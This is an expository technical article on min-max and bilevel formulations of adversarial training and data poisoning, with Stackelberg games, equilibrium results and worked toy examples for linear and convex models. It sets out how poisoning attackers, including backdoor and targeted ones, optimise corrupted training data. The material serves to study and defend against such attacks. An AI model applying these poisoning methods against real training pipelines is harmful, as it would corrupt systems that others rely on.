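# Min-max and bilevel formulations of adversarial training and data poisoning

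## Background: learners, attackers and nested optimisation

In adversarial training, a defence, the learner trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its current loss, in the hope that the finished model will withstand such perturbations in use. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Both are optimisation problems with another optimisation problem nested inside, because whichever party chooses first must account for how the other will respond.

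### Learning as minimising a loss

In both cases the learner does supervised learning. It has n examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and looks for a rule that also labels new inputs correctly. A toy road-sign classifier, for example, might take two measurements of a photographed sign, such as its redness and number of corners, multiply each by a weight, and add the results to an offset. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". The two weights and the offset are the model parameters, θ. On a plot with the two measurements as axes, θ defines a straight line that separates the inputs classified as stop signs from those classified as speed limits. A neural network has many more parameters and its boundary can bend, but training it still means adjusting θ.

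To adjust θ, the learner needs a loss ℓ(θ; x, y) that measures how badly the model does on an example. A score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one mostly stays flat when θ changes a little, so it gives no direction in which to move. Learners therefore use a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

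What the learner would really like to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over all the signs the model could meet. Nobody knows that distribution. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, describe the standard substitute, the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training set D:

L(θ; D) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

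Training adjusts θ to make L(θ; D) small. A model can fit D closely and still do badly on other data, so practitioners also measure its average loss on a held-out validation set. This validation loss, written V(θ), appears in the poisoning formula.

### Attacks at test time and at training time

An attacker can interfere with the road-sign classifier before or after training. After training, θ is fixed, so the attacker can only alter the model's inputs, for instance by putting a faint pattern on a stop sign to move its measurements across the line. Researchers call this evasion, and the altered input an adversarial example. Before training, the attacker can alter the examples in D, which moves the line itself.

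According to an OECD summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), documents real-world failures, including stop signs misclassified as speed-limit signs. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, defines three types of poisoning by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the model's error on clean test inputs in general. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify particular inputs while still classifying the rest correctly. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to associate a pattern, the trigger, with a label the attacker chooses, so that test inputs carrying the trigger get that label.

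On the road-sign plot, an indiscriminate attacker tilts the line until many stop signs fall on the wrong side. A targeted attacker wants to move one particular stop sign to the wrong side and leave everything else on the side it was on, which usually takes a boundary that can bend. Deep networks have the capacity for this, since they can memorise poisoned samples without much damage to their performance on ordinary ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). Backdoor attacks involve both training and testing, since the attacker must also place the trigger on the test input. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes this as a trade-off, in which the backdoor attacker needs more access but does not have to know the target images in advance.

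Any claim about these attacks depends on how much the attacker may change. In evasion, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and its size ‖δ‖ may not exceed the perturbation budget ε. The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the maximum norm, which lets every pixel change by up to ε. They treat it as a proxy for looking the same to a person and leave better proxies to future research. The same ε is a much tighter limit under the Euclidean norm. On an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by ε produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 28ε.

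Poisoning attacks are usually limited by how many points the attacker controls. P denotes the poisoned data, and κ denotes the poison fraction, which is the number of poisoned points divided by the size of the clean training set. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) gives an example on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The attacker adds noise to 9,000 of 45,000 training images, so κ is 0.2, and must keep the noise small to escape notice. A poisoning attack can therefore have a perturbation budget as well as a poison fraction.

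The denominator of κ matters when comparing studies. An attacker who adds 9,000 new points to 45,000 clean ones also has κ = 0.2, but the poison makes up only a sixth of the learner's training set. Cinà and colleagues class attacks that poison up to 10% of the training set as small and those up to 30% as medium. They doubt that attackers could control a substantial fraction of the data in many applications.

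### Leader, follower and best response

*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces the mathematics of leader-follower problems to economics. In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg studied two firms that sell the same good when one of them, the leader, can anticipate the other, the follower. The leader commits first. The follower sees that commitment and then chooses its best response, the action that is optimal for it given what the leader did.

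For example, suppose the price starts at 12 above the cost of a unit and falls by 1 for each unit that either firm produces. If the leader produces u units and the follower v, each earns 12 − u − v per unit. For a given u (up to 12), the follower earns most by producing (12 − u)/2. The leader knows this and substitutes it for v, so its own profit, 6u − u²/2, depends only on u. That profit is largest at u = 6, and the follower then produces 3.

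The general bilevel template has the same structure:

minimise F(u, v*(u)) over u, where v*(u) is the v that minimises G(u, v)

The leader chooses u to minimise F, and the follower chooses v to minimise G. The follower's best response to u is v*(u). The leader's problem is called the outer problem and the follower's the inner problem. *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (2017) treats the leader's choice as a parameter of the follower's problem, and a pair (u, v) as feasible for the leader only if v is optimal for the follower. A party that maximises a quantity, as each of the two firms does, fits the same template if the sign of that quantity is reversed.

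The template is ambiguous if the follower has several equally good responses. In an example from Salas, the leader minimises |u| + v, while the follower picks v between 0 and 1 to minimise −uv. The follower chooses 0 when u is negative and 1 when u is positive, but at u = 0 every v is equally good. An optimistic leader assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so it picks u = 0 and achieves an objective value of 0. A pessimistic leader expects a value of 1 at that point, so it prefers a u just below zero. It has no best choice, because a negative u closer to zero is always better. Such ties matter for neural networks because many different θ can fit the same training data equally well, and a poisoner may not know which of them training will reach.

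Now let the follower's objective be the exact negative of the leader's, G = −F. Minimising −F over v is the same as maximising F over v, so F(u, v*(u)) is just the largest value that F takes for that u. The template becomes a min-max problem:

min over u of max over v of F(u, v)

Every best response gives the leader the same F here, so ties don't matter. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) presents min-max as this special case and calls it much simpler to deal with than the general problem.

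One of their examples shows that this simplicity can be lost when a constraint links the two players' choices. Let F(u, v) = u² − uv − v², with u and v both between −1 and 1. For a fixed u, the follower maximises F by choosing v = −u/2, which gives 1.25u², and the leader minimises that by choosing u = 0. If v must equal u, however, F becomes −u², and the leader's best choices are the two ends of the interval. Both players' problems were convex, the easy kind, but the constraint made the combined problem non-convex. The two formulas below have no such constraint, because ε does not depend on θ and P does not restrict which θ the learner may pick.

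### The two standard formulas

In adversarial training the learner is the leader and the attacker is the follower. The leader's choice is θ, and the follower's choice is one perturbation for each training example:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

For each training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δᵢ within the budget that makes the loss at xᵢ + δᵢ largest. The outer minimisation chooses the θ that makes the average of these worst losses smallest, where the average is their sum over the n examples (written Σᵢ) divided by n. Each δᵢ appears only in its own term of the sum, so the inner problem splits into n separate searches.

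Mądry and colleagues write the same formula with an expectation over the data distribution instead of an average over a training set. They value the formula because it provides a guarantee. If the worst loss within the budget is small, no permitted perturbation can fool the model, even one that no existing attack would find. With a finite training set, the guarantee covers only the training examples, and robustness on new inputs needs separate evidence.

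In the min-max form, the attacker's objective is the negative of the training loss. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes a more general bilevel problem in which the attacker has its own objective. This problem reduces to the formula above when one loss is the negative of the other.

In data poisoning the attacker leads, with the poisoned data P as its choice, and the learner follows by training:

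max over P of V(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

D ∪ P is the combined clean and poisoned data, and L is the average training loss on that set. (If the attacker alters existing points instead of adding new ones, D is the set of untouched points.) θ*(P) denotes the learner's parameters after training on D ∪ P. V is the loss on clean validation examples, which stand in for the test inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. P can be any poisoned set within the allowed poison fraction and any perturbation budget. The problem fits the template with F = −V and G equal to the training loss.

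This is Cinà and colleagues' formulation of the indiscriminate case. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) explicitly models it as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker can only add a small amount of data to an otherwise unchanged training set.

The other types keep the inner problem and change the outer one. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) formulates targeted poisoning as minimising the loss on one chosen input, measured against the label the attacker wants it to receive. The attacker and the learner then both minimise, but with different objectives. Cinà and colleagues add a term that keeps the error on clean validation data low, so that the damage stays hidden. For backdoors, they measure the attacker's loss on validation inputs that carry the trigger.

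The attacker also needs to know the clean data, the type of model and the training procedure to compute θ*(P). Cinà and colleagues call this the white-box setting and concede that it is not always realistic, but they consider it useful as a worst case for testing defences. An attacker who knows less can optimise P against a substitute model and hope that the effect carries over to the real one.

### Why the inner problem is the obstacle

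To evaluate a single choice of u, the leader has to compute v*(u) by solving another optimisation problem. When u changes, the leader has to compute v*(u) again.

In adversarial training, the learner must complete n worst-case searches to compute the true adversarial loss of a candidate θ. It usually runs them with an iterative gradient method such as the PGD attack. For a neural network the loss is not concave in δ, so a search can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. The outer problem is also not convex in θ, and Mądry and colleagues give both facts as the reasons to doubt, before any experiment, that the problem could be solved in reasonable time. The loss a search finds is at most the true maximum, so a search that misses the maximum makes the model look safer than it is.

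In poisoning, evaluating a candidate P takes a full training run. The MNIST study with 9,000 corrupted images, *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, trains the linear model for its final evaluation with 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Evaluating 100 versions of the noise this way would take 100,000 steps, and a linear model needs about as little compute as any model. The attacker also wants the hypergradient, a derivative that measures how the trained model would change if the poison changed slightly. According to Goldblum and colleagues, early poisoning work on classical models required an inner problem that could be solved exactly. For deep networks, *Witches' Brew* calls direct optimisation intractable, because the attacker would have to carry derivatives back through the entire training procedure. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced a workaround that replaces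 full training with several steps of gradient descent and differentiates through those. The attacker then optimises the poison against a barely trained model, so it may work less well on a fully trained one.

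## How the two games relate: who moves first and whose loss counts

The adversarial training and poisoning formulas have the same two players but differ on four points. These differences determine how far a method or guarantee for one game applies to the other.

| | Adversarial training | Indiscriminate data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The learner commits to θ | The attacker commits to P |
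| Whose loss counts | One loss, which the learner minimises and the attacker maximises | Two losses: the learner minimises the training loss L, and the attacker maximises the validation loss V |
| The attacker's problem | A separate search for each example | One joint search, because all of P acts through the same θ |
| What the players know | The attacker sees θ, and the learner knows the norm and the budget ε | The attacker can predict how the learner will train, and the learner sees D ∪ P without knowing which points are poisoned |

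The attacker's problem in adversarial training splits into one search per training example. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that the problem also splits into one search per input when the attack is on a whole distribution of inputs.

A poisoner can't divide the work like this. A poisoned point affects the validation loss only by changing θ, and how much it changes θ depends on all the other points. Two poisoned points that pull a boundary equally hard in opposite directions may cancel out. An attacker who treats θ as fixed has no gradient to follow, because P does not appear in V(θ) and the derivative of V with respect to P is therefore zero. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* gives this as the reason gradient descent ascent, in which each player takes simple gradient steps on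 its own objective, fails on the poisoning problem.

The leader also needs to know more than the follower. It must know the follower's objective to predict the response, while the follower can observe what the leader did. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, call this assumption the common knowledge hypothesis. In adversarial training the learner is the leader, so it must guess the attacker's norm and budget.

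In data poisoning, the attacker has to anticipate how the learner will train. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* studies an attacker who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test data, which are often proprietary. Attacks that use only the training data often fail on deep networks. The learner trains on whatever data it has and doesn't need to know that an attacker exists.

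### One poisoned value and the order of moves

A learner that estimates an average is simple enough to solve by hand. It has nine clean values, all equal to 0, and one poisoned value p, which the attacker may set anywhere between −10 and 10. The learner fits a single number θ by minimising the average squared error:

L(θ, p) = (1/10) · [9θ² + (θ − p)²]

The minimum is at the mean of the ten values, θ = p/10. Suppose the clean validation values are also 0, so the validation loss is θ². A poisoner who moves first and wants to maximize this loss picks one of the two extreme values of p. With p = 10, the learner chooses θ = 1, and the validation loss is 1.

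Now suppose that the attacker maximizes the training loss and the learner minimizes it, which makes the game zero-sum. If the attacker leads, it still picks an extreme, the learner responds with θ = 1 or θ = −1, and the training loss is (9 + 81)/10 = 9, the max-min value. If the learner leads, it has to choose θ before the attacker chooses p. If it chose θ = 1, the attacker would answer with p = −10 and the loss would be 13. The learner's safest choice is θ = 0, where either extreme gives a loss of 10, the min-max value. Moving second therefore lowers the learner's loss by 1.

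For any function, the max-min value is at most the min-max value, an inequality called weak duality. For any θ′ and p′, the lowest loss the learner could reach against p′ is at most L(θ′, p′), which is at most the highest loss the attacker could reach against θ′. This holds for every pair, so it holds for the attacker's best p′ and the learner's best θ′. The highest loss the attacker could reach against any fixed θ is therefore an upper bound on the training loss that a poisoner can force, and certified bounds for linear and convex models build on this fact.

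The two values are equal if both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets and the loss is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. In the example, the loss is not concave in the attacker's choice, p, because it is lowest in the middle and highest at the ends.

A mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's choices, comes close to that. If the attacker plays 10 and −10 with probability one half each, the expected training loss is θ² + 10, so the learner can't get it below 10. This closes the gap only if the learner has to choose θ before the draw. A real poisoner doesn't get this benefit, because the learner trains on the value that was drawn and brings the loss back to 9.

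Moving first can be an advantage. In Stackelberg's duopoly, with the numbers used earlier, the leader earns 18, compared with 16 if both firms choose at the same time. Moving first helps there because one firm's profit is not the other's loss.

In the poisoning example, responding to the poison hurts the learner on validation data. If it had committed to θ = 0, its training loss would have been 10 and its validation loss 0. Responding lowers the training loss to 9 but raises the validation loss to 1. The order of moves also matters for neural networks, where *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports significantly different results when the defender moves first.

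### The zero-sum reduction of poisoning

A poisoner could avoid the bilevel problem by attacking the learner's training loss instead of the validation loss:

max over P of min over θ of L(θ; D ∪ P)

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* credits this zero-sum reduction to Koh, Steinhardt and colleagues. The reduction makes the attack easier to compute because P now appears directly in the function that the attacker maximises. The attacker can train the model, hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P without working out how θ would change.

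With a second poisoned value, an attacker who maximises the training loss can leave the estimate unchanged. The learner now has eight clean zeros and two poisoned values, each between −10 and 10. If the attacker supplies (10, 10), the learner arrives at θ = 2, with a training loss of (8 · 4 + 2 · 64)/10 = 16 and a validation loss of 4. If the attacker supplies (10, −10), the two values cancel and θ stays at 0, as it would with clean data alone, with a training loss of 200/10 = 20 and a validation loss of 0. An attacker who maximises the training loss therefore picks (10, −10).

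There is a general reason for this result. After training, this learner's loss equals the average of the squared data values minus θ². The average of the squares is 20 for both pairs, so their losses differ only because of θ², which is the damage that the attacker wants to cause. A larger θ² lowers the training loss because a learner that moves towards the poison also fits the poison better.

In this case the zero-sum game has a pure Nash equilibrium, because the pair (10, −10) and the estimate θ = 0 are best responses to each other. The training loss is 20 whichever player moves first. The attacker no longer needs to randomise, because it can occupy both ends at once with two values. But this equilibrium is useless to an attacker who wants to damage the model.

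If the model is flexible enough to fit any training set, the learner can bring the training loss down to about zero for every P, so the objective has about the same value for harmless and ruinous poison. The attacker then can't use it to choose between attacks, even though the validation loss may differ enormously from one P to another. Deep networks come close to this case. The main exceptions are training sets that contain the same input with contradictory labels, which no model can fit, and training runs that stop early.

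Koh, Steinhardt and colleagues tried to repair the reduction by giving the attacker a target θ that it wants the learner to reach. The attacker still maximises the training loss, but only over poisoned points that have low loss at the target.

This works in the example with a target of θ = 2 and a limit of 64 on each poisoned value's squared error at that target. The attacker can then use only values between −6 and 10, and the pair in that range with the highest training loss is the harmful one, (10, 10).

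However, the attacker must first find a good target. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes that the target usually comes from a cruder attack that flips the labels of a much larger share of the data, but that neural networks appear to resist label flips. The target may also not solve the original bilevel problem.

### Early games against spammers

Researchers studied games of this kind before deep learning, often with spam filtering as the application. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that data-mining algorithms assume the world doesn't react to them, whereas spammers and fraudsters change their data to evade the classifier. They set a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features of an email as independent pieces of evidence, against an adversary who plays optimally. The two players move simultaneously in the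 formulation, but in the implementation, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes, the adversary attacks one fixed naive Bayes model.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that such an adversary has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer it. Adversarial training still makes this assumption, but it is a cautious one for a defender, since an attacker who knows less can't do better.

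Other early models differ mainly in the order of moves. Globerson and Roweis (2006) used a min-max formulation, in which the learner prepares for the worst change the adversary could make to the data. Liu and Chawla (2009) let the adversary move first. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, their adversary perturbs the whole training set, the learner then fits a linear classifier, and a genetic algorithm searches for the solution. This setup is close to the modern poisoning formulation, except that a poisoner who only adds points leaves the clean ones intact.

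Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, returned to simultaneous moves but dropped the assumption that the players' losses are opposites. A spammer wants people to read an email and buy something, and the filter's loss when that happens need not equal the spammer's gain. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, developed the idea into two classifiers, a Nash logistic regression and a Nash support vector machine, and tested them on email. They also identified conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness is useful when the losses are not opposites, because with two equilibria the learner might play its part of one while the spammer plays its part of the other.

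A standard theorem guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium if each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set and minimizes a continuous function that is convex in its own choice. The game with one poisoned value has no pure equilibrium, because whatever p is, the learner moves to p/10, and the attacker then prefers an extreme value on the other side. The theorem doesn't apply because the attacker minimizes −L, which is concave in p.

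Suppose now that the attacker's loss also includes a penalty of 0.2p² for moving the value away from 0. Its loss becomes convex in p, and its best response to θ is p = −θ. The learner's best response is still θ = p/10, so the only equilibrium is θ = 0 and p = 0. The new game isn't zero-sum, because the penalty is added to the attacker's loss but not subtracted from the learner's.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the learner the leader. For example, an email provider deploys a filter, and the spammer then writes new emails with that filter in mind. An equilibrium requires that the spammer has a best response to every filter and that the provider has a best filter given those responses. The two choices don't have to be best responses to each other.

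A toy game from Naveiro and Ríos Insua illustrates the difference. In its one-dimensional form, the defender chooses a number a and the attacker a number b. The defender's utility is −7a − b², and the attacker's is −3(b − a)². The attacker's best response is b = a. A defender who anticipates this maximises −7a − a² and chooses a = −3.5. A defender who takes b as given always prefers a lower a, so no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. Naveiro and Ríos Insua assume throughout that the attacker has only one best response to each defence, which holds in the toy game.

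### Followers with several best responses

The literature has no single convention for breaking ties between the follower's best responses. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* uses the optimistic form, in which ties are broken in the leader's favor. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, use the pessimistic form in their general definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium. Two papers may therefore use the same term for different solutions.

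In poisoning, the optimistic and pessimistic readings can differ by as much as the whole effect of the attack. Suppose a model has two weights, each between −10 and 10, and its output on every training example depends only on their sum. The training data fix that sum at 0. The output on the validation examples depends only on the first weight, and the correct output is 0. An optimistic poisoner assumes that training will end with weights of 10 and −10, which give a squared validation error of 100. A pessimistic poisoner assumes that both weights will end at 0, which gives no error. Gradient descent starting from zero weights changes both by the same amount, so they end at 0, as the pessimistic poisoner assumes.

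The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are easy to misread because they describe the leader's attitude. In poisoning, the leader is the attacker, whose best case is the defender's worst. A defender who wants a guarantee that holds for whichever solution training reaches therefore needs to solve the optimistic version.

When the learner moves first, the cautious choice is the pessimistic version of the bilevel problem, in which an adversary with several equally good responses picks the one that hurts the learner most. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) applies this version to spam and other text. The learner minimises its loss on a fixed set of data plus its loss on the adversary's emails, and the adversary rewrites those emails to minimise a loss of its own.

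Benfield and colleagues mainly add a limit on how far the adversary can rewrite its data. Earlier pessimistic models had no such limit, so the adversary may prefer nonsense. Their example is a spam email that warns readers of a compromised account and asks them to click. They turn each text into a vector with the language model BERT and compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. A rewrite with the same message in other words has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and gives the adversary a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters has a similarity of only 0.735 but a lower loss, 0.443, so an unrestricted adversary would choose it. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the random string.

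In Benfield and colleagues' experiments, the restricted model does better on average than the unrestricted one. The user still has to choose the threshold, and the researchers concede that the right value could be found from spam emails together with their earlier versions, but that such data are rarely available.

With the losses chosen for text, the bilevel problem reduces to a min-max problem. The adversary's loss is the learner's loss with the labels swapped. For any one email, both depend only on the probability that the classifier assigns to spam, and one falls whenever the other rises. Because each email also has its own similarity constraint, an adversary that minimises its own loss maximises the learner's, and all its best responses give the learner the same loss. For the reduction to work, it is enough that the two losses rank the options for each example in opposite order, even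 if one is not the exact negative of the other.

Ties would matter if the adversary's objective also penalized the distance it moves an email. A small change that evades the filter moderately well could then score as well as a large change that evades it completely, but the large change would increase the learner's loss more. Benfield and colleagues describe an earlier model with such a penalty, but its solution method assumed that the adversary's problem was strongly convex and so had only one solution.

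### Which equilibria exist

When the learner moves first, as in adversarial training, a Stackelberg equilibrium exists under mild conditions. Gao and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth and width, with a continuous loss, a closed perturbation budget and every parameter confined to an interval from −E to E. For a given θ, the continuous loss reaches its maximum within the budget, so the attacker has a best perturbation for each input. The resulting worst-case loss varies continuously with θ, so it reaches its minimum over the permitted parameters. The θ at that minimum solves the adversarial training problem.

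This theorem depends on the limit on the parameters. If a network already classifies every permitted perturbation of every training example correctly, multiplying the weights and offsets of its last layer by ever larger numbers brings the cross-entropy ever closer to zero without reaching it, so without a limit there is no best θ. The theorem also does not provide a method for finding the equilibrium.

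Gao and colleagues make a stronger claim about the margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. They argue that the equilibrium network for this loss has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure. The proof has a gap because they assume that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors, which need not be true.

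Suppose we are choosing between two networks based on two images. Under the worst permitted perturbations, the first network has margin losses of −1 and −1, so it gets both images right. The second has −10 and 1, so it gets one wrong. The second network has the lower average loss, −4.5 compared with −1, but its robust accuracy is only 50%.

Robust accuracy also creates ties for the leader, because a small change in θ often changes no classification. The leader can therefore choose the most accurate of the equally robust networks, which is itself a bilevel problem. Gao and colleagues tried this with two small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the networks adversarially with the margin loss, then retrained them on clean images, letting the parameters change by at most 3%. The clean accuracy of the network with four hidden layers rose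 from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its robust accuracy stayed at about 40%.

If neither player sees the other's choice, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, but a pure one often does not exist. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of earlier results, Pinot and colleagues (2020) showed that their version of the test-time game has no pure Nash equilibrium and that mixed strategies give more robust classifiers, and Meunier and colleagues (2021) proved that equilibria exist when both players choose probability distributions. For a finite dataset, Gao and colleagues add that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever the loss is continuous and both players' choices come from closed and bounded sets. They also prove that the loss at this equilibrium is at most the loss when the learner leads with a single θ, and at least the loss when the attacker leads with a single set of perturbations.

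The road-sign classifier shows how far apart these values can be. Suppose the learner can choose between two networks, there is one stop sign, and the attacker has two possible patterns. The first pattern fools only the first network, and the second fools only the second. If the learner commits to a network first, the attacker fools it every time. If the attacker commits to a pattern first, the learner picks the network it doesn't fool and makes no error. If both choose at random, the error rate is one half.

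Randomising helps this learner because the two networks fail on different patterns and the attacker has to choose a pattern before the learner draws a network. If the attacker could see which network was in use, or if a single pattern fooled both, the error rate would go back to 1.

The third requirement is that no single model does as well as the mixture. In the averaging example, the learner gains nothing by randomising because the squared error is convex in θ, so the mean of several estimates does at least as well as a random draw from them. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in θ and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. Gao and colleagues regard mixed strategies as more powerful than pure ones for networks of fixed size, but they note that practitioners train single networks, and they leave practical methods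 for training mixtures to future research.

These results all concern global optima, but training by gradient steps finds local solutions at best. Fiez and colleagues use derivatives to define local equilibria, and their definitions also cover games that aren't zero-sum, such as poisoning. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player gains from a small change while the other's choice stays fixed. At a local Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader doesn't gain from a small change once the follower has responded to it. They prove that in zero-sum games, every stable local Nash equilibrium defined this way is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

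The converse fails. Suppose the leader chooses u to minimise F(u, v) = −u² + 4uv − 2v², and the follower then chooses v to maximise it. The follower's best response is v = u, which turns the leader's objective into u², so the leader chooses u = 0 and (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because with v held at 0 the leader's objective is −u², and any move away from u = 0 lowers it. If both players take small gradient steps at the same time, they still converge to (0, 0) in this example, but in other games the same steps cycle.

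## Exact analysis of linear and convex models

For some models, one of the two players' problems can be solved exactly, whereas gradient steps may cycle or stop at a local solution. If the classifier is linear, a formula gives the worst perturbation. If the training loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount), the learner has exactly one best response to any poison, and calculus gives the rate at which that response changes with the poison.

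### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

Let w be the vector of weights, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The classifier predicts the sign of w · x, the weighted sum of the measurements x. Adding an offset would not change the argument. The margin y(w · x) is positive if the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is the cross-entropy for this model. It falls as the margin grows, so an attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin.

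A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ), which is a sum with one term, y·wⱼ·δⱼ, for each measurement j. Under the maximum norm, the attacker can choose each δⱼ between −ε and ε without regard to the others. The lowest value of each term is −ε|wⱼ|, which the attacker reaches by moving the measurement the full distance ε in the harmful direction. This gives

smallest margin = y(w · x) − ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

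A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) has margin 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on the input x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1. The absolute weights sum to 3, so changing each coordinate by up to ε can lower the margin by up to 3ε. With ε = 0.3, the worst-case input is (0.7, 0.8), which lowers the margin to 0.6 and raises the logistic loss from 0.201 to 0.438. With ε = 0.6, the worst-case margin is −0.3 and the classifier gets the example wrong. No perturbation with ε below 0.5 can change the prediction.

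The sum of absolute weights grows with the number of measurements. For a 784-pixel image and weights of ±0.05, changing each pixel by 0.1 can lower the margin by 3.92.

*Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) gives the formula for the Euclidean norm, which replaces ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ| with ε‖w‖. In the example, ‖w‖ is about 2.24, so a Euclidean budget of 0.3 lowers the margin only to 0.83.

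With either norm, the learner can substitute the smallest margin into the loss and minimise the result over w, so no inner search is needed. The outer problem is convex because the negative of the smallest margin is convex in w and the logistic loss is a convex, increasing function of that negative margin. Both obstacles that Mądry and colleagues described for neural networks are therefore absent here.

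Salehi and Hassibi also worked out which classifier this training finds if a line separates the two classes. Ordinary training by gradient descent converges towards the max-margin classifier, the separating line farthest from its nearest training point. Their robust version of this classifier gives each example its own Euclidean budget and keeps examples with larger budgets farther from the line. They prove that gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges in direction to the robust classifier if one exists, the steps are small enough and the loss has a suitable shape, as the logistic loss does. Convergence is only logarithmic in the number of steps.

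If every example has the same perturbation budget, the robust classifier exists only when that budget is smaller than the distance from the max-margin line to the nearest example. When it exists, it is the max-margin line, so adversarial training run to convergence gains nothing over ordinary training. The robust and max-margin classifiers differ when the budget varies between examples. In a simulation with 100 examples, 40 measurements and perturbations on 40% of the examples, the robust classifier had lower error on new data once the perturbations were large.

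### Robustness as regularisation

Learners often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss so that the model doesn't fit noise. This is called regularisation. A support vector machine (SVM) combines such a penalty with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin if the margin is below 1, and 0 otherwise. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that the penalty does the same job as preparing for an attacker. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes out the two equivalent problems:

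min over w of λ‖w‖ + Σᵢ hinge(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

min over w of max over δ₁, …, δₙ with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖* ≤ λ of Σᵢ hinge(w; xᵢ − δᵢ, yᵢ)

The number λ is the strength of the penalty in the first problem and the attacker's total budget in the second. The norm ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm in the penalty. The maximum norm is the dual of the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

A perturbation of size c lowers a margin by at most c‖w‖, so the whole budget can add at most λ‖w‖ to the total hinge loss. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget on one example whose margin is already 1 or less, where the loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. The argument requires such an example, and one always exists when the classes are not linearly separable, because every w misclassifies at least one example.

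The equivalence can fail when the data are separable. Suppose the data have a single feature, with a positive example at 1 and a negative example at −1, and λ = 0.5. The penalised problem has its minimum at w = 1, with a value of 0.5. The robust problem has a value of 0 at w = 2, because moving either example by 0.5 still leaves it with a margin of 1.

The attacker in this theorem also has one budget for the whole training set, whereas in adversarial training it has a budget of ε for each example. With separate budgets, the penalty goes inside each example's loss. For w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.3, the attacker lowers every margin by 0.9. That raises the hinge loss by 0.9 for an example with a margin of 0.5, by 0.4 for one with a margin of 1.5, and by nothing for one with a margin of 3. Unlike ordinary regularisation, adversarial training therefore stops penalising the weights once all the examples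 are far enough from the boundary.

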